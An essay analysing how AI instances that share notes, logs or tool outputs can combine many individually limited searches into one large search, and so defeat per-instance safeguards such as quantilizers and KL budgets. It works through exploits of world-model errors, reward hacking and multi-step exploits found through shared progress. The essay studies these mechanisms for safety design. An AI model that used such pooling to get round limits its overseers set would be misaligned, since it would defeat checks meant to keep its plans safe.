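# How information shared between AI instances turns many limited searches into one cumulative search

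## World models, safety checks and limits on how hard an AI searches

An AI agent that plans ahead predicts where each of several plans would lead and carries out one that scores well. Its predictions come from a world model, a description of how actions affect the world, and any world model of a complicated setting contains mistakes. One proposed safeguard is to limit how many plans the agent may compare, so that it is unlikely to find one that scores well only because of a mistake in the model.

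Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of such an agent. Each copy, or instance, has its own task and may consider 100 plans before it acts. The instances all record their findings in one shared notebook, which they can all read. No instance breaks its limit, but together they can consider a million plans, and when a plan scores well for one instance, the other 9,999 can use it. How much protection remains depends on what the limit guarantees for a single instance and on how developers check that a plan is safe.

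### Safety proofs hold inside a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such checks with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car, the world model covers the rest of the car, other road users, the road and the weather. The specification is a ranked set of driving rules, and the verifier must show that the driving software follows them in the scenarios the model covers.

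The strongest evidence is a formal proof. If a proof isn't feasible, an upper bound on the probability of a violation also counts, as does an estimate of that bound that improves the longer the verifier runs. All of these hold only relative to the world model. If the car's model leaves out black ice, a proof about braking distances applies only to roads without it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to allow too many outcomes rather than too few.

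They also give a formula for the remaining uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, then the real system should meet the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%, which is a weak guarantee for a system with a proof of safety. The formula also takes ε as given. Engineers might estimate it on ordinary plans, but the planner carries out the plan that ranked highest among many, and the model may be wrong more often about that plan.

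Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how accurate the model has to be when a powerful search runs against it. They are more direct about specifications, saying that one that relies on a proxy for harm may need to be highly accurate if the system under test is a strong planner. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats errors in the model and errors in the specification as separate faults, since planning can fail even with accurate predictions if the safety objective is missing.

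The British research agency ARIA funds work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) explains that the programme dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems in November 2025. The programme now concentrates on open-source tools for modelling and verification, with cybersecurity as the first application, and is due to end in late 2027, according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*.

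### Why the best-scoring plan is often an overrated one

If a model estimates the value of three plans that are all worth zero, and each estimate has its own random error drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate will average 0.85. This happens because picking the highest estimate selects the most favourable error. With 100 such plans the highest estimate averages about 2.5, and with a million about 4.9. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed more generally that anyone who takes estimates at face value and picks the best option should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased.

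*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a planner overrates its chosen plan when it picks the one with the lowest predicted cost from N candidates. If the candidates hardly differ in reality, the overrating is about σ√(2 log N), where σ is the typical size of the model's errors. The formula assumes independent, bell-curve errors and a list of candidates fixed in advance. The overrating grows very slowly with N. Going from 100 plans to a million less than doubles it, and the chosen plan gets no worse in reality, so on these assumptions alone there would be little reason to worry about large searches.

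Real planners can do worse than that. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested planners that search inside learned world models, which predict how a scene will change after a series of movements. In one task, the agent has to get through a door in a wall. The planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws 300 more around those, and repeats. Tian and colleagues executed the planner's current plan after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. At round 30, the current plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

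Their explanation is that some plans have a low predicted cost because they work and others only because the model has misjudged them, and a longer search can find more of the misjudged ones. On this task, the model's predicted cost separated failing plans from working ones about as well as chance. Clipping the actions to the range seen in training reduced the losses but didn't eliminate them, because the model can still misjudge a sequence of individually ordinary actions.

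This does not happen everywhere. Of the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tried, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Jia and colleagues found a similar split across four simulated environments. In two, the planners failed mostly because they never tried a good plan that the model would have ranked higher, so a better search could help. In the other two, the model ranked bad plans first. In one of those, a set of robot-arm tasks, the measure the planner used to score plans separated success from failure well when applied to the real outcome, but hardly at all when applied to the predicted one. Which case applies depends on the size of the model's errors. When they are large, the best-scoring of many candidates is usually the one the model overrates most.

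*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares several planners on a navigation task. Predicted reward exceeded actual reward by nearly the same amount for all of them, and a planner that combined gradients with sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling did. This suggests that a more capable optimizer is not necessarily more dangerous. In contrast, *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) found that harder search against a learned scorer of human preferences lowered the true return on every task but one, though this is only indirect evidence about world models. With a perfect scorer, harder search maintained or improved the return on every task but one, which suggests that the scorer's errors were the main problem.

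*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls the first pattern regressional and the second extremal. In the regressional pattern, the score is the true value plus noise, and selecting for a high score also selects for some of the noise. In the extremal pattern, strong optimization leaves the region where the score tracks the true value and reaches plans that behave quite differently. The extremal pattern is harder to anticipate because a weak search may show no sign of it.

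### Best-of-k, quantilizers and the bound C/q

The simplest bounded search is best-of-k selection, which draws k plans, scores them and carries out the best. A more cautious design is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

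What makes the quantilizer interesting is a guarantee that needs no knowledge of where the model's errors are. Write P(a) for the probability of plan a under the trusted distribution, c(a) for the harm in that plan which the score leaves out (zero or more), and C for the average of c(a) under P. The quantilizer throws away everything below the top fraction q and scales up the rest by 1/q, so that the probabilities add up to one again. A plan that survives has probability P(a)/q, and one that does not has probability zero. No plan has become more than 1/q times as likely as before. The average harm therefore cannot have grown by more than that factor either:

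expected harm = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q)·c(a) = C/q,

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's own probability for plan a. Suppose one plan in 100,000 from the trusted distribution is an exploit, a plan that scores well because of a model error, and count each exploit as one unit of harm. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% then carries out an exploit at most once in 1,000 choices. The bound is tight only if every exploit sits in the top 1%. That is less far-fetched than it sounds, given that exploits are by definition plans that score well.

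Best-of-k has a matching guarantee. The winning plan's harm cannot exceed the total harm of all k candidates, which averages kC. An agent that compares 100 plans therefore has an expected harm of at most 100C, the same bound as for a top-1% quantilizer. This holds only if the candidates come from the trusted distribution. The planner that Tian and colleagues tested redraws its candidates around earlier winners, so the guarantee no longer applies after the first round. A plan copied from a notebook isn't a fresh draw from the trusted distribution either, so sharing plans changes the candidates' total expected harm.

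*When to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy offers a better worst-case guarantee of this kind. Any strategy that makes some plan far more likely than it was under the trusted distribution will do badly if the hidden harm is in that plan. A maximizer is the extreme case because it puts all its weight on one plan. The same page explains that the guarantee depends on the harm being one-sided. If a plan's unscored effects can be hugely good as well as hugely bad, rare benefits may offset rare disasters in the average, and the top fraction q may contain the disasters without the benefits. The only safe choice is then to imitate the trusted distribution unchanged.

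Quantilizers also have practical problems. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate C. They also worry that lowering q will seem to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent has to make many choices. Even in the simplest case, the bound applies to one choice, and an agent that makes a thousand choices has a thousand times the expected harm.

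### Selection bits and KL divergence

Selection bits measure search strength independently of the task by counting how many times a search could have halved the set of candidates. Picking the best of k plans uses up to log2(k) bits: one for two plans, about 6.6 for 100 and about 19.9 for a million. A top-1% quantilizer also uses about 6.6 bits. The scale can mislead because the bound on harm grows in proportion to k, so three more bits raise the bound eightfold.

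The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a related measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over plans drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each plan has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses KL divergence as a rough gauge of how much optimization a system has applied. Its formula for best-of-n selection, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives about 6 nats for n = 1,000, or about 8.5 bits, a little under the ceiling of 10 bits.

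Their experiment used language models' answers, so it too is a proxy for the world-model case. One large model stood in for human judges, and smaller models learned to imitate its ratings. Gao and colleagues then selected answers by the smaller models' scores and checked them against the large model's ratings. The large model's rating first rose and then fell as selection became stronger. Under best-of-n, it followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the scoring model. They chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held at n = 60,000. They argue that simple regressional noise could not have caused the fall, because under such noise the true rating keeps rising with the score.

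Gao and colleagues caution that KL cannot be used to compare optimization methods, because reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model step by step toward higher scores, used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. They also note that a system can drift a long way in directions unrelated to the score, and that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. A one-line tip from another instance could be such a change, so a low KL figure does not necessarily mean that little has passed between the instances.

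### The channels between instances

A channel is any route by which one instance's findings can affect what another does. There are four main kinds, and their speeds depend a good deal on the set-up.

- Shared stores, such as a common memory, a forum or a code base, carry whatever an instance writes down, including finished plans, and others can often read it within seconds.
- Logs carry the record of what an instance did, dead ends included, and they take effect when another instance or an engineer reads them, which may be minutes or days later.
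- Tool outputs carry side effects: a database query or a test run returns something different because another instance changed what lies behind it, and the next call already picks this up.
- Deployment training, which updates a model's weights on data from its use, carries habits instead of texts. It has to wait for the next training run, typically weeks or months, but then reaches every later copy at once.

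The tools ARIA is funding include a shared store of the first kind. In the design Ammann describes, each agent works on its own replica of a database of models, specifications and proofs, and its additions spread to the other replicas in the background. The database can reject any theorem without a valid proof. This keeps out false theorems as long as the proof checker and its axioms are sound, but it would still admit a true theorem about a mistaken world model.

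## The case that limiting each instance is enough

A developer could leave all these channels open and rely on a limit for each instance, set according to the total number of instances. On this view, nobody needs to monitor the information shared between instances, because the expected harm of many limited searches is just the sum of the individual harms.

### How expected harm adds up

If each of N instances is a quantilizer with an expected harm of at most C/q, the total expected harm is at most NC/q. This holds even if the instances tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, because correlation changes the spread of outcomes but not the average. Suppose each of 10,000 instances has a one-in-a-thousand chance of carrying out an exploit. The expected number of exploits is ten regardless of correlation. If the chances are independent, the actual number will usually be near ten, but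 if they are perfectly correlated, it will be zero 99.9% of the time and 10,000 otherwise. A developer who worries mainly about thousands of exploits happening at once needs to know more than NC/q.

The bound also sets a minimum for q. To guarantee that the expected harm from one round of choices stays within a budget B, q must be at least NC/B. In the earlier example, one trusted plan in 100,000 is an exploit, and each exploit counts as one unit of harm. With 10,000 instances and q at 1%, the bound is ten exploits per round. Raising q to 10% lowers the bound to one exploit and reduces each instance's search from about 6.6 selection bits to 3.3. At a budget of 0.1, q reaches 100%, and the instances simply imitate the trusted distribution. No choice of q can guarantee less harm than that, so keeping a larger fleet within the same budget requires a safer distribution to imitate. Imitation may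 be acceptable, though it gives up the extra performance that was the reason to search. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction.

An instance might also get around its limit by handing the job to an unrestricted optimizer. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the trusted distribution gives such delegation a low probability. That is a fair reply for a single agent, but if instances routinely hand each other work, the trusted distribution would presumably give delegation a high probability.

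The sum NC/q also leaves out harms that require two actions together. For example, one instance might take a backup pump out of service while another schedules maintenance on the main pump. Each quantilizer can make its own action up to 1/q times as likely, so the combination can become up to 1/q² times as likely, or 10,000 times at q = 1%. This can happen even if the two instances never exchange information.

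### Fewer errors, and less reason to search for them

Dalrymple and colleagues offer three further arguments about the world model and the specification, not the limit on search. The first is their formula (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the maximum probability that the model is wrong at each step and n is the number of steps. If ε is one in a million, an instance that takes 1,000 steps has a guarantee of 99.9%. For 10,000 such instances, n is ten million, and the probability that none of them meets an error could be as low as 0.005%. A 99% guarantee for all 10,000 instances would require an ε of about one in a billion. The formula also requires the chance of an error to stay within ε at every step, given no earlier errors.

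Developers can keep n small. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. They would also monitor it for signs that the world model is inaccurate and hand control to a trustworthy backup if they found any. Both measures work for a fleet if the errors show up in what the monitors observe before they cause harm.

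Their second argument is that the model should, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than can really occur. A model of a car might predict only that the car will stop in 30 to 60 metres. If the true distance always lies in that range, a proof that covers the whole range holds for every plan, including one that a powerful search picked out of a billion. The search then has no error in the model to exploit, which is the best argument for not worrying about the size of the search.

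It is hard to get such a range for everything that matters. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that engineers can write adequate models by hand for some controlled settings, but that models of an economy or an ecosystem may have to be learned from data. They warn that many learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in novel situations. For human behaviour, they propose listing a set of possible behaviours and checking the plan against each. A set wide enough to be sound may rule out most useful plans, while a narrower set can miss something and leave an error for a search to find.

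They also argue that accurate models must be possible if AI is dangerous, since the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. This argument is less convincing for exploits. An agent can find by chance a plan that scores well because of a model error, without understanding why, and the verifier's model may lack whatever accurate knowledge the agent has.

The third argument is about the specification, which Dalrymple and colleagues want to be possible to satisfy completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". For example, an instruction to keep a reservoir's level as low as possible always rewards further search, but an instruction to keep it below five metres with 99.9% probability stops doing so once a plan achieves that.

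A satisfiable specification gives less protection the harder it is to meet. Suppose an agent draws plans from the trusted distribution and carries out the first one that passes, and that a fraction p of trusted plans pass. Each passing plan becomes exactly 1/p times as likely, so the expected harm is at most C/p, as for a quantilizer with q = p. If one trusted plan in five passes and one in 100,000 is an exploit, the chance that the agent chooses an exploit is at most one in 20,000, however long it may search. If only one plan in 50,000 passes, up to half of the passing plans could be exploits. Satisfiable specifications therefore work best for tasks that a trusted human would often get right anyway. If the agent must also maximize something, such as profit, while meeting the safety specification, the pressure to search remains.

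### An error rate on ordinary plans is the wrong error rate

The formula (1 − ε)^n treats errors as accidents, although a planner that ranks plans by score favours the overrated ones. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a small example of how fast the error rate can then rise. It concerns a language model trained against an AI judge, so it is a proxy for the world-model case. The model produces a bad output with probability ε, and the judge mistakenly scores bad outputs higher than good ones by a margin γ. Training with strength β multiplies the probability of each output by e^(β × score) and then rescales, which makes the new probability of a bad output

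εe^(βγ) / (1 − ε + εe^(βγ)).

When ε is 0.001 and γ is 1, 13% of outputs are bad at β = 5, 50% at about β = 6.9, and 96% at β = 10. All three cases use the same judge, which looks accurate on ordinary outputs.

Testing more ordinary outputs is a slow way to find the bad ones. If there are 1,000 different bad outputs, a theorem by Dandapanthula and colleagues implies that experts could label 1.8 million ordinary outputs and still, with 95% probability, miss some of them. About 20,000 labels are enough if the experts label outputs that the model might come to favour after training. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with ordinary samples left the reward hacking in place, while using samples the model might come to favour reduced it.

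A supporter of per-instance limits can answer that limiting the search lets the guarantee cover errors the search selects for, as well as accidental ones. If the world model is wrong about a fraction ε of trusted plans in every situation the agent can reach, a quantilizer runs into errors at a rate of at most ε/q, and the guarantee over n steps becomes (1 − ε/q)^n. For one instance with ε at one in a million, q at 1% and 1,000 steps, the guarantee falls from 99.9% to about 90%. No such correction works for an unrestricted maximizer, since it may meet an error at every step.

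### What quantilizers did in practice

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the true one. These tests are also a proxy, because the flaw was in the reward and not in a world model. In the first task, a car had to reach a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game with a penalty, hidden from the agent, for trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey trained ordinary reinforcement learners on the stated rewards and trained the quantilizers to imitate the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations.

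The reinforcement learners gamed the stated reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them on the true reward. Limiting the search thus prevented most of the damage. But a quantilizer clearly beat an imitator of all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, and only at q = 1%, which left it about 38 of 3,835 demonstrations to learn from. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, so it would have been better not to search at all.

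The theory didn't predict where quantilization would help. The guarantee requires one-sided harm, which for Carey means that the unstated part of the reward has an upper limit. If that part has only a lower limit, Carey says, either full optimization or plain imitation offers a better guarantee. Pinball was the only task that met the condition, but quantilization did best in the hopping task. Carey notes that a quantilizer trained on a sample of demonstrations only approximates the ideal one, which may explain some of the mismatch. He also says that Mishra and colleagues (2017) independently developed the same method for planning in a learned world model, though they did little analysis of why it worked.

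### When the trusted policy is only an imitation

C/q is an average over a trusted distribution, which in practice is likely to be a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can be close to such an imitator, as measured by KL divergence, without being close to the people. Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the imitator cannot be sure of that and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

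Their main theorem describes how an agent could use this. An imitator that has never seen how people behave after a new kind of event must keep many possibilities open, and if it favours simple explanations, it must give a fair amount of weight to simple rules of behaviour. "Maximize the reward from now on" is a simple rule. An agent can therefore wait for an event that is new but easy to describe and then switch to near-optimal pursuit of its reward. The KL divergence this adds depends only on the lengths of the descriptions of the event, the reward and the target. More training data hardly helps, since simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

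The theorem concerns an idealized learner that no one can build, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a real language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a chat and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. A KL budget limited how far it could diverge from the untrained model over the whole conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. An AI judge preferred the untrained model's teaching to that of the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons.

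A top-1% quantilizer can use at most 4.6 nats on a single choice, while 10 nats are enough to make something that happens in one of 22,000 conversations happen in all of them. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they conclude that the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than expected from its budget. Silence is a simple policy, but not because it is optimal, so the experiment did not confirm every step of the theory.

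The bound C/q still holds despite this criticism, but C is now the average harm under the imitator. That average may be much larger than it would be for the people, and testers who look only at human behaviour won't see it. Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator would give it and asks a human for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, an agent that stays close to this imitator also stays close to the demonstrator. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently, and an agent limited in this way would sometimes have to stop and wait for help.

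Later work has tried other ways to make limited selection safer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes methods for stopping selection near the point where the true reward starts to fall. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead makes the scorer deliberately pessimistic. With this scorer, a language model trained without a KL limit did better than one trained with a limit, even though it ended up far from where it started. With an ordinary scorer, the limit helped a great deal. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds pessimism to best-of-N selection and proves that this improves on the plain version, though only in a very simplified setting. These results suggest that distance from a trusted policy is a rough proxy for the risk of exploits, and that a better scorer can make a strict limit unnecessary. They do not resolve the objection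 of Cohen and colleagues, which is about limits that rely on an imitator.

### When instances no longer draw afresh

The sum NC/q no longer holds once instances copy plans from the shared notebook instead of drawing their own. If a plan had a probability of one in 100,000 under the trusted distribution, it becomes about 100,000 times as likely for an instance that copies it, although the limit was supposed to be 100 times. That instance may have considered only one plan, so a count of its own search would show almost none.

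Redefining the trusted distribution as what a trusted person would do after reading the notebook makes the inequality hold again, but it changes C. If people who read a notebook containing an exploit would use it one time in ten, C is 0.1 in that situation. With q at 1%, the bound is then ten exploits per choice, which rules nothing out. Even with q at 100%, 10,000 instances that imitate such readers would carry out about 1,000 exploits.

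KL budgets probably have the same weakness. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the agent used most of its budget in the first few replies, because silence became more likely under the model once the transcript contained some. A note from another instance could have a similar effect by putting an unusual pattern into the context before the agent has made any choice. The experiment had only one agent per conversation, so this is an extrapolation. If it is right, the first instance uses its budget to make the discovery, and the others can follow it while staying well within their own budgets.

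## The case that the limit must cover all connected instances

The opposite view is that instances that can use each other's findings amount to one searcher, so a limit on search has to cover all the work that led to a plan, including the work of other instances. Sharing half-finished work can do more than copying a finished plan, which multiplies the number of disasters, because it can lead to exploits that no instance would have found within its own limit.

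### When every instance copies the winner

Suppose N = 10,000 instances each draw m = 100 plans from the trusted distribution and post them with their scores. Every instance then carries out the plan with the highest score. Let C = one in a billion be the chance that a plan from the trusted distribution is disastrous.

Without sharing, each instance carries out the best of its own 100 plans. The chance that this plan is disastrous is at most mC, or one in ten million. Across 10,000 instances, the expected number of disasters is at most 0.001, so the chance of at least one disaster is also at most 0.001.

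With sharing, all instances choose the same winner from Nm plans, or a million. The winner can be disastrous only if at least one of the million plans is, so the chance of any disaster is still at most NmC, or 0.001. But all 10,000 instances carry out the winner, so the bound on the expected number of disasters becomes 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. Correlation alone would not have changed the average. It has risen because each instance now acts on the best of a million plans, although it drew only 100 itself.

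The effect of sharing depends on the kind of disaster. If the first disaster would destroy everything of value, sharing doesn't change the bound. But if each instance runs a different town's water supply, an average of ten failures represents a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 supplies fail at once.

If every instance copies the winning plan, the fleet would have to reduce K, the total number of plans it considers, until NKC = 0.001 to get back to 0.001 expected disasters. That gives K = 100, so the limit meant for one instance would have to cover all 10,000 instances combined.

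Real fleets may be less exposed than this, because a winning plan is useful only to instances with a similar task. If the plan is useful to only 100 of the 10,000 instances, the bound on the expected number falls from 10 to 0.1, which is still 100 times the figure without sharing.

The damage also depends on instances copying the top-ranked plan in the pool. Suppose each instance instead picks at random from the top 1% of the pool, which is 10,000 plans. The pool contains 0.001 disastrous plans on average, and an instance picks any particular plan with a probability of at most one in 10,000, so each instance's risk is again one in ten million. A fleet could therefore share its candidates safely for one round if every instance quantilized over the pool, though each would have to pass over better plans that it could see.

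### When an exploit takes several steps

Now suppose an exploit needs five steps, such as five changes to a plan that together mislead the model. An instance must find them in order, and each try finds the next step with a probability of one in 1,000. An instance that may make 100 tries succeeds only if at least five of them do, which has a probability of

Σ (100 choose j) × 0.001^j × 0.999^(100 − j), summed over j = 5 to 100, ≈ 7 × 10^-8.

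For 10,000 isolated instances, which pass no information to one another, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 7 in 10,000.

With a shared store, an instance that finds a step writes it down, and the others start from there. Each step takes 1,000 tries on average, so all five take 5,000, which is the combined budget of 50 instances. The fleet has a million tries, so it is practically certain to succeed. An even chance of finding the exploit requires about 47 connected instances or about ten million isolated ones, and no instance exceeds its limit in either case.

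Instances can contribute to the same search without running at the same time. If 50 instances run one after another and each reads its predecessor's log, they get as far as 50 that run together. A cap on the number running at once would only slow the search down, so a fleet-wide limit has to include instances that have already stopped.

All of this assumes that an instance can tell when it has found a step. A thief can solve a combination lock with five dials of 1,000 positions each one dial at a time if each dial clicks at the right position. But if nothing happens until all five are right, a random try has a 10^-15 chance of success, and a million tries have about a one-in-a-billion chance. Sharing notes then saves only the effort of repeating combinations.

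A world model may reveal partial progress without anyone intending it, if a partly finished exploit already raises the predicted score. A safety check that lists the conditions a plan failed reveals progress on each condition, which is far more feedback than a check that returns only a pass or a fail.

The clicks also have to be fairly reliable. Suppose ten false leads look as promising as each true step, and nobody can tell them apart until the exploit is complete. The instances must then look for the second step from 11 starting points, the third from 121 and the fifth from 14,641. At 1,000 tries per starting point, the whole search could take about 16 million tries, and the fleet has one million. So the case for a fleet-wide limit is much stronger for exploits that show partial progress clearly than for exploits that work all at once or not at all.

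### Parallel search with and without communication

In *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2015) calculated how much speed a group of searchers loses when its members cannot communicate. They imagined an endless row of boxes, one of which contains a treasure. If k searchers can coordinate, they divide the boxes among themselves and finish k times as fast as one searcher. If they cannot, they will sometimes open the same box. Their best method is then to pick at random, from a range that keeps widening, among boxes they have not yet opened themselves. This makes them (k/4)(1 + 1/k)² times as fast as one searcher. For 10,000 searchers, that is about 2,500 times as fast, or a quarter of the speedup they would get with coordination.

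That result applies when an adversary may choose where to hide the treasure. *Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure* (Korman and Rodeh, 2016) finds that the loss is only a factor of about three if the treasure is placed at random. *Collaborative Search on the Plane without Communication* (Feinerman, Korman and colleagues, 2012) finds something similar for k searchers who start from one point on a grid and look for a treasure at distance D. If they know k roughly, their search time is proportional to D + D²/k, and even unrestricted communication could improve on that only by a constant factor. If they don't know k at all, the search takes longer by slightly more than a factor of log k.

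Isolation therefore hardly delays the first discovery of an exploit that can be found in one look. It helps by keeping the other instances from learning of the exploit. This fits the calculation above, where sharing didn't change the chance of at least one disaster.

Communication matters much more when each observation gives only weak evidence. In *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013), k players face the same row of slot machines and want to find one whose average payout is within ε of the best. One pull gives little information about a machine's average, so they have to try each promising machine many times. If the players never communicate, each has to do all of this work alone, so 10,000 players are no faster than one.

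If each player may send only one message, at the end, a group of k players can be √k times as fast as one player, or 100 times as fast for 10,000 players. Each player explores a small random selection of machines, tests its favourite further and reports the result. The best machine then appears in enough reports to stand out. If the players can exchange messages over a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ε), the group is k times as fast as one player, which is the maximum possible. These figures leave out logarithmic factors. *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction* (Tao, Zhang and Zhou, 2019) later proved almost tight limits on the speed-up that a given number of rounds allows.

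Some model errors are probably more like slot machines than treasures, because an instance would need many trials to notice them. For example, the model might slightly overrate a whole class of plans, or a trick might get past a safety check only now and then. Instances that compared notes only a few times could search for such errors almost as fast as instances in constant contact, so limiting them to occasional communication would give little protection. These speeds assume that the instances cooperate as well as possible. Instances that are busy with separate tasks, and record whatever they happen to notice, would be slower.

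### How selection bits add up over rounds

If 10,000 instances each have 100 plans and pool them once, the ceiling rises from 6.6 selection bits to 19.9. Pooling adds log2(10,000), or 13.3 bits, and a fleet ten times larger would add only another 3.3.

Repeated rounds of selection add far more. Suppose a plan has five parts. In each round, 10,000 fresh instances each propose 100 versions of the next part, and the fleet keeps the best one and builds on it. Each round can make the chosen part a million times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. After five rounds, the complete plan can be 10^30 times as likely, an increase of about 100 bits, or 19.9 per round.

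The guarantee soon fails under repeated rounds of pooled selection. If one complete trusted plan in a billion is disastrous, the bound on the chance that the fleet's plan is disastrous is 0.001 after one round. After two rounds the same formula gives 1,000, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Similarly, a blind guess at all five steps of the exploit succeeds with a probability of 10^-15, so finding it takes about 50 bits of selection. One pooled round can't supply that much, but five rounds can supply twice as much.

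Even a single instance can gain from searching in rounds. If it splits its 100 candidates into five rounds of 20, it can make a plan up to 20^5, or 3.2 million, times as likely. That is a gain of 21.6 bits, which is larger than the gain 10,000 instances get from pooling once. A limit on candidates therefore has to come with a limit on rounds, whether it applies to a fleet or a single instance.

All of these figures are upper bounds. Reaching them depends, as before, on the instances being able to recognise partial progress. If the score of one part is a poor guide to how well the finished plan will do, most of the selection in the early rounds is wasted.

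### A short note can carry the results of a long search

One instance can also pass selection bits to another in writing. Up to a few extra bits, a quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q scores about as well as a perfect optimizer whose entire output must fit into log2(1/q) bits.

The quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer because there are only 2^n messages of n bits. If the trusted distribution gives short messages a substantial share of its probability, the best n-bit message has a probability of roughly 2^-n. A quantilizer with q slightly below that probability picks only plans that score at least as high as that message.

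The optimizer also does at least as well as the quantilizer. If it has a fixed, numbered list of random plans from the trusted distribution, it can specify a plan by its number. About one plan in 2^n belongs to the top fraction 2^-n, so the first such plan usually appears within a few times 2^n entries, and its number takes only a few more than n bits to write down.

This can be read as a criticism of quantilizers, since few people would trust a superhuman optimizer merely because its messages were short. The criticism is limited because the equivalence is about scores and requires a trusted distribution that favours short descriptions, which a distribution of human actions may not do. But the second half of the argument is enough for shared stores, because a note of n bits from an instance that has searched hard can give its reader about n bits of selection. The 100 bits from five rounds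 of fleet-wide search fit into 13 characters of plain text, and an instance with a limit of 6.6 bits can read them without drawing any candidates.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), which is about analysts who examine the same data repeatedly, gives a matching upper bound. Suppose an analysis based on any message fixed in advance goes wrong with probability at most β. If someone instead writes a k-bit message after looking at the data, the probability is at most 2^k × β. The proof adds up the risks of the 2^k possible messages.

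This applies to a world model if we treat the places where the model is wrong as the unknown data. Suppose an instance has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of ending up with an exploit after reading any note written before the model was searched. If the note's author has searched the model first, a ten-bit note raises that bound to about one in 10,000. A 24-bit note, which is only three characters long, raises it above one, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. With most notes, the actual chance would be far below the bound, because their authors did not choose them to produce exploits. But a store that puts high-scoring plans first does favor plans that exploit the model's errors.

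Limiting the average amount of information in a note isn't enough, as Dwork and colleagues also show. If no note can make any outcome more than twice as likely, a risk of one in ten million at most doubles. If notes are instead limited to one bit on average, the same risk can rise to about 2%, because a few notes may carry a great deal of information. For example, a store with thousands of trivial entries and one complete exploit would have a low average.

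### A world model as a reused test set

Dwork and colleagues developed this theory, adaptive data analysis, because researchers often reuse their test sets. A test set is a sample of examples that researchers hold back to check a design on data that was not used to build it. Each result reveals a little about the sample's accidental features, and the next design can take advantage of them. After many rounds, a design may do well on the test set but no better than before on new data.

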